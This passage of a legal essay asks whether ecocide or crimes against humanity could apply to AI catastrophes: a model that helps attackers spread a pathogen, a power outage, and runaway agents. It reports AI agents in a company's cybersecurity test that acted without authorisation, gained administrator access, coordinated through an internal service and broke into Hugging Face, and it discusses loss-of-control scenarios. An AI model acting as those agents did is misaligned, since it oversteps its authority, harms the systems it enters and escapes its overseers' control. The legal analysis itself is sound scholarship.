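The incidents come closer to loss of control than to ecocide. The agents did things that nobody had authorised and their developers did not notice at the time. But a system can be unsupervised and still be controllable. OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, and Anthropic's test runs had already ended. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, both incidents were probably deviations.

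The copied data is another example of how little "irreversible" excludes. A company can change a password, but it cannot be sure of recovering every copy of a private file, so that part of the harm is strictly permanent. The harm would still fail the repair test, because no community, institution or essential service was lost. It would also fail the original harm test, because the lasting damage was not severe.

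Unauthorised access to computers is illegal in many countries, but a prosecutor would have to find an unlawful or wanton act by someone at the company, such as continuing a test without adequate isolation. OpenAI's report includes relevant facts. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to discover that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took that service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it. It resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. What the people involved knew about the danger is a separate question from whether they responded well.

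An endangerment offence concerns what was likely to happen, so the small amount of damage does not settle the question either. If the agents had altered popular models on Hugging Face, the changes could have reached a great many users. But having the access to do that does not make it likely, and the evidence suggests the agents were trying to pass a test. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless calls the attack "a major warning shot".

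After the attack, a developer who ran a similar test with the same weak isolation could hardly call another break-in unforeseeable. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described AI agents as unable to sustain the long autonomous operation that a loss of control would require. Five months later, hundreds of agents worked together for several days inside another company's systems, though this was still far short of a permanent escape.

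## How likely the catastrophe must be, and what the developer must know

Because ecocide is an endangerment offence, a charge in the runaway-agents case could be based on what the agents were likely to do. A court would then have to decide how likely an AI catastrophe must be, and what evidence shows that a developer knew of the risk.

### Punishing the danger before the damage

If a crime of AI catastrophe required the catastrophe to happen, as murder requires a death, courts could never apply it to human extinction, because nobody would be left to hold a trial. Perhaps they could not apply it to a permanent loss of control either. For these outcomes, courts could only use an endangerment offence.

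Another argument against requiring actual damage is based on luck. Robinson, a law professor who has worked on drafting ICC crimes, explains in *Your Guide to Ecocide* (2021) that chance often determines whether a reckless choice causes harm, and that the fault lies in going ahead despite foreseeing the harm. Robinson adds that others may reasonably think a crime as grave as ecocide should require actual damage.

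An example in Rethinking SLIC's legal blog post *Who could be held responsible for ecocide under the Rome Statute* supports that second view. Two oil tankers leave port, and both captains know their crews have skipped crucial safety procedures. One ship ruptures and the other arrives safely, yet both captains are equally guilty of ecocide. The post questions whether the law should treat them alike, and warns that mistakes about risk could lead to premature prosecutions.

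A court could deal with the tankers by giving the first captain a longer sentence. But after human extinction, there would be no court to try the developer responsible. Only developers who had taken the risk without causing extinction could be tried, and each could cite humanity's survival as evidence that the danger was small. That evidence would be weak, since a person who plays one round of Russian roulette survives five times out of six.

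The Panel left open whether the danger may be indirect, as with coal mining, which harms the atmosphere only when somebody else burns the coal. Rethinking SLIC infers from the Panel members' fossil-fuel examples that they meant to include such cases. This matters in the pathogen case, where releasing the model kills nobody until the attackers use it. The article refers to damage "being caused by those acts", and a defence lawyer would argue that the attackers' acts caused the deaths. That argument is much weaker in the runaway-agents case, because the developer's own system would do the damage.

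### Whether such a crime has a precedent

In its commentary, the Stop Ecocide Foundation presents endangerment as familiar in international criminal law. It cites the war crime of excessive attack in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), which is complete once the commander launches the attack, and genocide, which can be committed without destroying the group. Robinson adds the war crime of declaring that there will be no survivors.

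The political theorist Catriona McKinnon reached the opposite conclusion in *Endangering Humanity* (2017), which proposes the crime of postericide. She sees torture as a precedent for punishing conduct regardless of its outcome, but accepts that postericide would be new because international law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment.

The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "endangerment." A crime of endangerment may be one that requires no harm, or one that people commit by taking a risk. The Rome Statute includes both kinds.

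| Crime | Must harm occur? | What the accused must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive attack, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | No | That the attack will cause the damage |
| Genocide | Yes, to some members, though the group may survive | The aim of destroying the group |
| Misuse of a flag of truce, Article 8(2)(b)(vii) | Yes, death or serious injury | That death or serious injury could result |
| Medical experiments on people in enemy hands, Article 8(2)(b)(x) | No, serious danger to their health is enough | That the experiment will endanger their health |
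| Ecocide, as proposed | No | A substantial likelihood of the damage |

McKinnon's denial is too sweeping, because the article on medical experiments uses "endanger" and applies even if the victim recovers. But the Panel's two main precedents are narrower than ecocide would be. A commander who launches an excessive attack knows the damage will happen, and a person who commits genocide wants the group destroyed. Neither resembles a developer who takes a risk and hopes nothing will go wrong.

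The closest wording on likelihood is in Additional Protocol I, which bans methods of war that "may be expected" to cause grave environmental damage, but this is a rule for the conduct of war rather than a crime with its own penalty. The Panel is therefore right that international law already has crimes that require no harmful result, and McKinnon is right that none of them covers recklessly endangering whole populations. Ecocide would combine recklessness with the lack of a required harmful result, two features that the Statute has so far kept mostly apart.

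The lack of a close precedent is mainly a political obstacle, since states can create a crime without one. McKinnon notes that national laws often punish danger alone, as with drunk driving or selling hazardous products. But Christopher Lentz, in the same ICC Forum debate as Killean, expects some states to consider a crime too broad if it requires no damage.

### Near certainty, likelihood and recklessness

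Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default mental element. Where a crime requires a consequence, the accused must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Panel acknowledges some debate about these words but notes that most decisions and commentators take them to require awareness that the consequence is nearly certain.

Almost no AI developer could be guilty under that default standard, because developers are unlikely to want a catastrophe and could not be nearly certain of causing one. Robinson makes the same point about polluters, who rarely set out to harm the environment and can seldom be sure that they will. The Panel thought the default standard would miss conduct that was highly likely to cause grave damage, so it required awareness of a "substantial likelihood" instead.

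Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, objects in Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* that awareness of a substantial likelihood is not knowledge. The ICC's judges require a person to be aware that the result is "virtually certain", he writes, and the Panel's standard is closer to recklessness. He suspects the Panel kept the word "knowledge" because the Statute's drafters had overwhelmingly opposed recklessness. Karnavas, in *Ecocide*, also criticizes the Panel's mixture of terms as "confusing if not troubling".

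In its commentary, which predates Heller's post, the Panel openly describes the standard as "recklessness or dolus eventualis". It defends the standard by arguing that the harm test is already very demanding, so only people with significant blame for grave damage would be liable. This answers the charge of concealment better than the charge of bad drafting, because states would vote on the article, not the commentary.

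Heller is right about the word "knowledge", but changing it would make little difference to an AI case. His redraft replaces it with "awareness" but keeps the phrase "substantial likelihood", so he and the Panel agree on the likelihood of harm a person must foresee.

Article 30 also allows a lower standard, since it applies "unless otherwise provided". Heller finds recklessness only in the rules on child soldiers and on superiors' responsibility for their subordinates. Robinson lists more departures from the default, including the misuse of flags of truce. Anastacia Greene, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Mens Rea and the Proposed Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021), thinks the closest match is the rule for civilian superiors, who are liable if they "consciously disregarded" clear information about their subordinates' crimes. She adds that the original drafters considered and rejected dolus eventualis,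 which may make the ecocide amendment harder to pass.

Heller points out that the two terms in the Panel's commentary also differ. Recklessness concerns what a person foresees, while dolus eventualis also requires an element of will, usually described as accepting the result. Suppose an executive believes a release will probably cause mass deaths but goes ahead, hoping that it won't. She is reckless, but a court might not find that she accepted the deaths. The text of Article 8 ter mentions only knowledge, so it should cover her.

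It would not cover an executive who sincerely believed that the model's safeguards had reduced the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent, even if that belief was foolish. An optimistic executive who had not looked closely at the risk could therefore be innocent even if a better-informed colleague was guilty.

### Small chances of enormous harm

The Panel gave no figure for "substantial". It used "high likelihood" in the same passage, which suggests a considerable probability, and strict construction would lead a court to require a higher probability in cases of doubt. An 80 per cent chance would almost certainly be enough and a 1 per cent chance almost certainly would not, but where the line falls between them is guesswork.

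This has a strange effect when the possible harm is very large. Suppose states had rewritten ecocide to count human deaths as damage in their own right. A developer then releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths, meaning the probability multiplied by the number who would die, is

**0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000**

The table compares this release with two other acts.

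| Act | Chance of the harm | Harm if it happens | Expected deaths | Substantial likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that might cause extinction | 1% | 8 billion deaths | 80 million | Probably not |
| Releasing a model that helps attackers spread a pathogen | 80% | 40,000 deaths | 32,000 | Probably |
| Dumping waste that ruins one river system | 80% | Severe, lasting damage but no deaths | None | Probably |

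The first release has 2,500 times as many expected deaths as the second, but only the second would probably be criminal. The person who dumped the waste could also be convicted, provided the dumping was unlawful or wanton.

A prosecutor could add together the chances of all outcomes that meet the harm test, so they would not have to prove that extinction itself was likely. If a release carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a 4 per cent chance of killing millions and a 25 per cent chance of killing thousands, the total would be 30 per cent. This helps the prosecutor when a very dangerous model would probably cause smaller disasters too, but not when a system would almost certainly either behave well or take over completely.

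A criminal court has good reasons to disregard small chances. A person who takes a 1 per cent risk is usually less to blame than one who takes an 80 per cent risk, and a conviction at the ICC carries an exceptional stigma. Small chances are also very hard to measure. If the true chance in the extinction example were 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent, expected deaths would fall from 80 million to 800,000, but no expert could reliably tell a court which figure was right.

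### Three ways to cover smaller chances

Drafters could let the required probability fall as the harm rises. For illustration, the crime might require better-than-even odds for thousands of deaths, one in ten for millions and one in a hundred for extinction. The scale needs a lower limit. A 50 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to 5,000 expected deaths, and if that number were enough for the crime, a chance of extinction of about one in 1.6 million would also qualify.

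Almost any ambitious technology might carry odds like that. McKinnon's examples of possible catastrophes include experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A prosecutor could allege a one-in-a-million danger that physicists could not disprove. A minimum probability of 1 per cent would protect the physicists in most cases. But honest experts could still disagree about whether an AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe was 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and a court in doubt would have to acquit.

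Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, do not need a probability figure because they rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delaying action against grave harm. They conclude that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. The principle is a sensible basis for regulation, but uncertainty that justifies a safety rule is not enough by itself to establish criminal liability. Killean reports Gillett's suggestion that the principle could help ICC judges by focusing on whether the accused knowingly took risks and failed to prevent harm. She notes that some would find this too close to negligence for an international crime.

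The philosopher Henry Shue offers a more structured test, which McKinnon adopts. Beyond a minimal level of likelihood, he argues, people should ignore questions of probability when three conditions hold:

1. The possible losses are massive.
2. The likelihood is significant, because people understand well how the losses would happen and the conditions for them are building up.
3. The cost of prevention is not excessive, given the size of the losses and other important demands on resources.

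Shue developed these conditions for climate change, where scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure their build-up. Advanced AI easily meets the first condition, but it is harder to show that it meets the second. McKinnon herself puts AI among the technological dangers for which there is far less evidence and reliable theory than for environmental ones.

The answer also depends on the kind of AI disaster. Biologists understand how a pathogen spreads, and a developer can test whether its model gives expert help in making one. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents escaped a test and worked together, but the incident did not show how agents could go on to take permanent control. Shue's conditions would therefore fit the pathogen case better than extinction caused by runaway agents, the outcome that most needs a test for small probabilities.

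The third condition would cause arguments too. Delaying a model may cost its developer billions of dollars and deprive patients of medical research, so judges would have to weigh harms against benefits, much as they would in the test for "wanton" acts.

McKinnon describes postericide as "conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She compares it with drunk driving, where a prosecutor has to prove only that the driver's blood alcohol was above the legal limit, not that this particular driver was likely to hit anyone. For postericide, the prosecutor would show that the conduct belonged to a type that creates or worsens a process capable of wiping out humanity. The accused would still have to act intentionally or recklessly.

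This removes the need to calculate the odds in each trial, but somebody has to set the limit in advance. Legislators can set an alcohol limit because many thousands of crashes show how the danger rises with each drink. No such record exists for human extinction. If the crime were defined as "training an advanced AI model", it would cover every leading laboratory, and if it were defined as "releasing a model that will destroy humanity", the prosecutor would again have to prove the danger.

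A narrower offence could work for some cases. States might prohibit releasing a model that had given expert-level help with a biological weapon in an agreed test, unless the developer had fixed the problem. Developers would know the rule beforehand. However, the rule would go out of date as models changed, and strict construction would stop judges from extending it to dangers the test did not measure. It is still the most practical of the three approaches for a criminal court, because the court would have to establish a fact about the model and would not have to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe.

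### What would prove that a developer knew

Whatever likelihood the crime required, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was aware of it, so surveys of AI researchers would be of limited use. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They report that these respondents put the chance of a catastrophe causing human extinction at 10 per cent or more, although they also cite a second survey for that figure.

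Those results are now four years old, but a more serious limitation is that they forecast the effects of all AI systems over a century, which is very little evidence about one company's decision to release one model. They also don't show what the accused believed, since a developer can know that colleagues are worried and sincerely disagree with them.

Statements by the heads of laboratories are better evidence of belief. Druzin and colleagues list Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among prominent people who have expressed worry about existential risk from AI. An executive who had publicly estimated a 10 per cent chance of extinction would find it hard to claim later that the idea had never occurred to them. But the estimate would probably concern future systems from many companies, and 10 per cent may not be "substantial".

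Druzin and colleagues add that most experts who give such warnings think the probability is unclear, and therefore impossible to dismiss, rather than high. Under the Panel's wording, this distinction could decide the case, because a person who believes nobody knows the probability is not aware that it is substantial.

A developer's findings about its own model would be much more useful to a prosecutor. In August and September 2026, OpenAI made public statements about its model GPT-6 Astra and the level of cyber capability that the company calls Critical. The wording of such statements would matter at a trial, because executives have reason to suspect a dangerous capability if their company cannot rule it out, but they know about it if tests confirm it.

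A model may be unlikely to cause harm even when its capability to do so is confirmed. Suppose tests show that a model can disable a power grid. The company estimates a 30 per cent chance that attackers will get past its safeguards and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that they will cause severe and widespread harm. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Without the safeguards, it would be close to 20 per cent. A company that announced the capability and then restricted access could therefore use the same records in its defence.

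The calculation changes when very many people can use a model. If 1,000 people each made one attempt at an attack, with an independent chance of success of only 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent**

An executive who had seen both figures could not defend the release by pointing out that each attacker would probably fail, because the release was a single decision that exposed the public to all of them.

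Compliance with safety standards would count in the developer's favour. Opinio Juris' *Of Ecocide and Misanthropy* (2026) argues that a genuine attempt to follow international environmental law can be evidence that a defendant lacked a guilty mind, and that judges are better at assessing such attempts than at weighing environmental damage against economic benefits. Gillett's definition goes further and excuses conduct that strictly follows international law and that a competent national authority has approved.

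The argument is weaker for AI because there is no comparable body of international safety law. Druzin and colleagues find that existing rules cover matters such as privacy and consumer safety, but not human extinction. Obeying a privacy law is no evidence that a developer took care to prevent a catastrophe. If the only relevant standards were the company's own, a court would also have to decide whether they were adequate.

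### Discouraging people from recording warnings

If internal warnings are the best proof of knowledge, a cautious company lawyer might advise staff to stop writing them down, or to cancel the tests that produce them. McKinnon recognises this danger in her proposal, and concedes that there would be a case for leaving the law as it is if the crime led powerful people to hide what they were doing and so increased the risk of near extinction.

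The definition makes the problem worse by requiring actual knowledge. Thorough testing creates evidence against a company's executives, who may remain honestly ignorant if the company tests nothing. Drafters could reduce the advantage of not testing by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The rule for civilian superiors offers a model because it covers those who "consciously disregarded information", but it assumes that the information already exists. The crime would therefore also have to cover an executive who suspected a serious danger and blocked the test that would have confirmed it.

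Reporting duties like those in California's SB 53 also help, because a company subject to them cannot lawfully respond to a new criminal law by keeping no records. But the company can comply with those duties and still discourage its engineers from writing frank emails.

The crime should also give developers a reason to look for danger. If testing honestly and then making a real attempt to fix the problem counted strongly against guilt, a record of warnings would protect executives who acted on them and harm only those who read them and went ahead regardless.

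General predictions about extinction prove little about a particular release, but executives would probably stop making them in public if prosecutors could use them in court. A rule that such predictions cannot by themselves prove knowledge would hinder prosecutors very little and would help keep the public informed.

### Many developers, each adding a little risk

Suppose 20 companies each release a model with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

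**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent**

The combined danger is substantial on almost any view, but no single company has created a substantial danger. Each executive could know how large the combined danger is and still be innocent, because Article 8 ter concerns damage caused by "those acts", meaning the acts the accused committed.

The Panel would let a prosecutor combine several acts, but its commentary does not mention combining the acts of unconnected people. The 2026 post on Opinio Juris interprets ecocide as covering acute harm by one actor, or by several with a common criminal plan, but not the combined effects of a whole industry such as farming or aviation.

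The Rome Statute's rules on joint responsibility would help only within a company or between partners. In Rethinking SLIC's example of a coal mine, a chief executive or an official who approved the mine might be a joint perpetrator by making an essential contribution, and under Article 25(3)(d) even a minor supplier might be liable for knowingly contributing to a group's crime. In an AI company, the same rules could reach the executives who approved a release, and perhaps the engineers and the firm that rented out the computers. The blog raises the concern that this would criminalise people with only a remote part in the harm.

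Article 25(3)(d) requires a group acting with a common purpose. Companies racing to release models first have competing purposes, even though the race increases the danger from all of them. This would be different if they had secretly agreed to skip the same safety tests.

Rosemary Mwanza, writing in the same debate as Killean, sees support for individual liability in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change. The court held that states must take care to prevent serious harm to the climate even though many countries cause it together. She reasons that criminal law can target individual contributions to a shared risk even more readily. However, a state can breach its duty of care even if its share of emissions is small, whereas ecocide requires the accused's acts to make grave damage substantially likely. The opinion may justify writing a crime that covers shared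 risks, but it does not change what the 2021 definition of ecocide requires.

McKinnon's wording suits the problem better because it covers conduct that "exacerbates" an existing danger of extinction as well as conduct that creates a new one. Each of the 20 companies could meet that description. So could a cloud provider or an investor, unless the law also required a significant contribution. McKinnon would exclude ordinary people's daily activities, because she does not consider their small contributions to climate change wrongful. For AI, drafters would still have to decide whether adding 5 percentage points to the risk was enough, and a developer would have to know how much risk it contributed as well as the total risk.

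## Whether crimes against humanity already cover an AI catastrophe

The ecocide wording fits AI poorly, mainly because it protects the environment. Article 7 of the Rome Statute, on crimes against humanity, protects people directly, so a prosecutor in the pathogen case could charge the 40,000 deaths as murders without showing damage to soil or water. If Article 7 also covered the developers who make such disasters possible, states would have little reason to write a new crime.

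### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, extermination, torture and a residual category of "other inhumane acts". An act on the list becomes a crime against humanity only in a particular context. In a report on cyberwarfare, a group of legal experts, the Council of Advisers (2022), breaks that context into five parts: an attack on civilians, a policy behind it, its widespread or systematic nature, a link between the accused's act and the attack, and knowledge of the attack. In the form used earlier for ecocide, the crime requires:

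**a listed act, committed as part of [an attack on civilians that is (widespread OR systematic) AND follows a state or organisational policy], with knowledge of the attack**

The Rome Statute defines an "attack" as a course of conduct in which people commit listed acts many times, so it need not involve soldiers or weapons. But the attack must be "directed against" civilians, and ICC judges have taken this to mean that civilians are the main target and not incidental victims.

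"Widespread" refers to the number of victims, the sense that the Panel borrowed for ecocide. An attack can be either widespread or systematic, but the policy requirement applies in both cases. However many people die, there is no crime against humanity unless a state or an organisation was behind the killing. Under the court's Elements of Crimes, the state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack. Deliberately failing to stop an attack can be enough in exceptional circumstances, but only if the failure is consciously aimed at encouraging it.

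### Deliberate attackers

The attackers in the pathogen case committed thousands of murders, and probably extermination, which covers mass killing. The defence seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that one release of one pathogen is a single event rather than a course of conduct. Mary Robinson, then the UN's human rights chief, called the attacks of 11 September 2001 a crime against humanity, although they lasted only a morning.

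The harder question is whether a small group is an "organisation". ICC judges disagreed about this in 2010, when they authorised an investigation into violence after Kenya's elections. The majority asked whether a group was capable of acts that infringe basic human values. Judge Kaul, dissenting, thought the group had to resemble a state. Ten people in a rented laboratory would fail Kaul's test. Under the majority's test, the model's help would count against them, because it gave them a capability that few groups outside governments have had. The trial judges in the *Katanga* case in 2014 also focused on a group's capacity to carry out an attack, so the prosecutor would have the stronger argument.

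Someone who carried out the same attack alone would fall outside Article 7 on either view. National courts could convict that person of 40,000 murders, but the ICC could not convict them of a crime against humanity. This gap will matter more if AI makes it easier for one person to do what once required a group.

The outage case leaves open whether anybody ordered the agents to act. Suppose a government did, to force concessions from its neighbours. Officials who cut off electricity for three weeks would be virtually certain that some hospital patients would die, so the murder charge would be sound. Extermination would be harder to prove. It includes depriving people of food or medicine, but the deprivation must be "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population", and these officials wanted concessions. "Other inhumane acts" could cover survivors who suffered greatly or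 were seriously injured. If the agents had stopped only card payments, most victims would have lost money or convenience, and neither loss is listed as a crime against humanity.

### Developers with no hostile aim

The developer's conduct in the pathogen case meets almost none of the elements of a crime against humanity. Releasing a model to the public is not an attack directed against civilians, even if civilians die as a result. The company's policy was to sell software, not to attack civilians. When it released the model, there was no attack for its executives to know about.

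The default mental element in Article 30 would also protect them, because they did not think it nearly certain that anyone would die. Ecocide's "substantial likelihood" standard is much better suited to AI on this point.

An executive's knowledge can change during a disaster. Suppose nobody ordered the outage, but after a week an executive learns that the company's agents are cutting off hospitals, and keeps the agents running because stopping them would breach valuable contracts. Further deaths are now virtually certain, so the executive may have the intent required for murder. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company had a policy of attacking civilians, and indifference to their deaths for the sake of profit probably doesn't count as such a policy.

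In the runaway-agents case, nobody has committed a listed act, because nobody has died or suffered serious injury. The Rome Statute punishes attempts, but an attempt requires intent to commit the crime, and this developer wanted the agents under control.

If the agents later killed people without any human direction, it would be hard to find a person who had committed a crime. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, describes what some scholars call a "hard AI crime", in which nobody can trace responsibility back to a person's wrongful act. A few scholars would punish the AI system itself. Coco, like most international lawyers, rejects this because an AI system lacks the awareness that guilt requires and cannot experience punishment.

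A prosecutor might try to treat the AI agents as the "organisation". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, shared information and coordinated an attack. But even if a court accepted this rather strained reading, it could convict only a human who knew of the agents' attack and acted as part of it.

| Person | Attack directed against civilians | State or organisational policy | Knowledge of the attack | Listed act, with intent |
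|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in a small group, pathogen case | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Lone attacker with the same pathogen | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of the model they used | Not by the developer | Not the developer's | No, at release | No |
| Official who orders the outage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if deaths or grave suffering are virtually certain |
| Developer whose agents cause the outage by accident | No | No | No | No |
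| Developer in the runaway-agents case | No | No | No | No |

### Suppliers who help somebody else's crime

A developer who commits no international crime may still be guilty of assisting someone else's. In the pathogen case, the attackers are probably guilty under Article 7, so there is a crime the developer could have assisted. According to Coco, the main obstacle is Article 25(3)(c), which requires a person who assists to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company that releases a model for profit does not have that purpose. Other international tribunals have convicted people who merely knew that they were assisting a crime, but the ICC's text is narrower.

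Article 25(3)(d), on contributing to a group's crime, is more promising. Coco thinks it could apply to a technology supplier who keeps providing an AI system to a client knowing that the client intends to use it to commit crimes. In the pathogen case, a developer could be liable under this provision if it ran the model on its own servers, saw from its monitoring that a particular group was planning mass murder, and left the account open. A developer that published the model and never heard of the attackers could not, because it didn't know what the group intended.

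Military suppliers have a closer relationship with their customers, and war crimes are easier to prove in some respects. A war crime requires an armed conflict but not a widespread or systematic attack or a policy, so a single unlawful strike can be enough. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, considers whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute.

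Coco gives the example of a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city even though it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon misidentifies a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, the general's recklessness could have been enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. Under the ICC's default standard, it probably would not be. If the general is not guilty, there is no crime for the weapon's supplier to have assisted. There is also no crime to assist if a fully autonomous system did everything that would otherwise have been criminal.

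Hassan and Osman are more confident, arguing in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people who provide the means for crimes by AI-based weapons are highly likely to be liable under Article 25(3)(c). This is hard to reconcile with the word "purpose" in that article. Their argument would hold for a supplier who wanted the civilians killed, but an ordinary arms contractor's purpose is to make money.

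A supplier's terms of use could become evidence on this point. A Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) reports that OpenAI, after public criticism, said its systems should not be used for autonomous weapons or to directly facilitate lethal targeting. A company with such a rule could cite it to show that it did not want to help with unlawful killing. If the company removed the rule for a customer it knew was bombing civilians, that would be evidence of the opposite. *Code of War* stresses that companies can revise these commitments, so they are a weak substitute for legal limits.

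Complicity therefore covers suppliers who know about particular criminals and keep helping them, but not a developer who exposes the public to unknown attackers, as in the pathogen case.

### The prosecutor's policies on new kinds of harm

In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published two policies that apply existing crimes to new circumstances. The American Society of International Law reports that the policy on cyber-enabled crimes, issued on 3 December, treats the Rome Statute as fully applicable to conduct in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction.

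The cyber policy is directly relevant to the outage case. Examples listed by the Philippine broadcaster GMA Network include cyber attacks on essential services that cause death or serious injury to civilians. Such attacks must still be connected with an armed conflict or with a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The policy also covers digital help with a crime that is not itself digital. An AI model's advice on spreading a pathogen could be such help, though the rules on complicity would still protect a developer who knew nothing of the attackers.

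The prosecutor's office launched the second policy, on the environment, on 4 December. According to ASIL, it lets prosecutors pursue the four existing crimes when these cause serious environmental harm. The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* explains that polluting or destroying nature can displace, injure or kill people. *From Policy to Practice* (Sarliève and Martini, 2026) says severe environmental harm "can now be prosecuted as an international crime", which is too broad if it suggests a new offence.

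A prosecutor charging crimes against humanity would present environmental damage as a way of harming people, whereas ecocide treats the damage itself as the crime. If attackers used an AI-designed poison to contaminate a city's reservoir, the prosecutor would charge them for the deaths.

Both policies show that existing crimes can cover new methods, and states do not need a new crime merely because someone used software to commit murder. But a policy guides prosecutors and cannot bind the judges or change the Statute, which requires an attack on civilians, so a careless release would still not qualify.

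Comments published on the website of the ICCBA, the court's bar association, criticized the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) for dealing inadequately with semi-autonomous and opaque AI systems. They recommended that the policy explain how the rules on intent, complicity and command would apply when such systems influence human decisions.

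Supporters of an ecocide law still see a need for one alongside the environmental policy. In *Historic ICC Policy Puts Ecological Harm at the Centre*, Stop Ecocide International welcomes the policy as strengthening the foundations for a separate crime. This position is consistent because the existing crimes still depend on attacks, wars or plans to destroy a group, and a mining company can ruin a river without any of these. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI company that endangers a city.

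### Adding mass destruction to the list

The most detailed proposal to widen Article 7 comes from the Global Accountability Network, a group of prosecutors and practitioners who work with law students. In *Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity*, Lane, Liniova and colleagues (2026) propose a twelfth act, covering the destruction of things that civilians need for their "survival, dignity, or security". Their examples come from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the paper does not discuss AI.

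The proposal would fit a deliberate version of the outage case well. A person could commit the crime by destroying essential objects, making them useless or depriving civilians of access to them. This would cover attackers who locked the operators out of a power grid, even if every machine remained intact. The act must also have caused, or been intended to cause, great suffering, serious injury or profound indignity on a large scale. Attackers who intended such harm could therefore be convicted even if engineers restored the power before it occurred. The proposal's coverage of hospital records is less certain, because it takes its definition of civilian objects from the law of war, and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an "object" under that law.

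The proposal would change almost nothing for AI developers. Lane and colleagues still require an attack on civilians that the accused knows about, and the accused must intend the destruction or know that it is virtually certain. The crime would not cover a developer whose agents shut down a grid by mistake.

As drafted, the crime would also be hard to prosecute in peacetime. The prosecutor must show that military necessity did not justify the destruction and that incidental harm was clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. According to the paper's foreword, the crime could occur outside a conflict, but an attack by a criminal gang has no military advantage to weigh against the harm. A separate rule for peacetime would solve this.

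Lane and colleagues add that prosecutors could already charge mass destruction as an "other inhumane act". They cite the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which used that category for forced marriage. Such a charge is plausible for a blackout that causes severe physical or mental suffering, but less so for harm to "human dignity" alone, which their version of the category includes and Article 7(1)(k) does not mention. They also cite *Lubanga* on the meaning of Article 7, although the charges in that case were war crimes.

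### A crime of seeking superintelligence

A second proposal is a single note aimed at AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. A draft treaty on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, would ban certain AI research and leave punishment to national law. The note suggests that countries "may wish to explore" extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth".

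How much this would cover depends on what "at the expense of" means. If the researcher must want people to suffer, the crime would apply to hardly anyone, because people who try to build superintelligence generally say it will benefit humanity. If endangering people is enough, the crime would cover every researcher who deliberately pursued superintelligence, including one who sincerely believed it was safe. A court applying strict construction would lean towards the first meaning.

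On the second meaning, the suggestion would remove most of what makes something a crime against humanity, since it would require neither deaths nor an attack. It would punish a line of research because of what it might lead to, which effectively makes it an endangerment offence. It would still not cover the developer in the pathogen case, whose model could be far short of superintelligence, or the runaway agents case, unless the agents came from an attempt to build superintelligence.

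### Lowering the mental element

Neither proposal deals directly with recklessness. Coco discusses a more radical idea from the legal scholar Christine Carpenter, who would apply strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous". A court would consider the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could have removed it and how unusual the activity was. This might make people liable even when nobody can prove their state of mind. But it would treat a careful developer and a reckless one alike, and Chatham House observes that the gravity of an international crime counts against liability without fault. Requiring at least recklessness would be more defensible.

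### The negotiations for a separate convention

States can also revisit the definition outside the ICC. Unlike genocide and war crimes, crimes against humanity have no treaty of their own that requires states to punish them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference to negotiate one, with sessions in 2028 and 2029. The negotiations will start from draft articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2019.

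The draft articles do not mention AI, and their definition closely follows Article 7, including its requirements of an attack and a policy. They would therefore cover the same deliberate attackers as Article 7 but still not reckless developers. They would be useful for AI because they could widen who can bring a case and against whom. States that have stayed out of the ICC, such as the United States and China, could join a convention based on the draft and prosecute in their own courts. The draft also provides for states to hold companies liable where appropriate, which the ICC cannot do.

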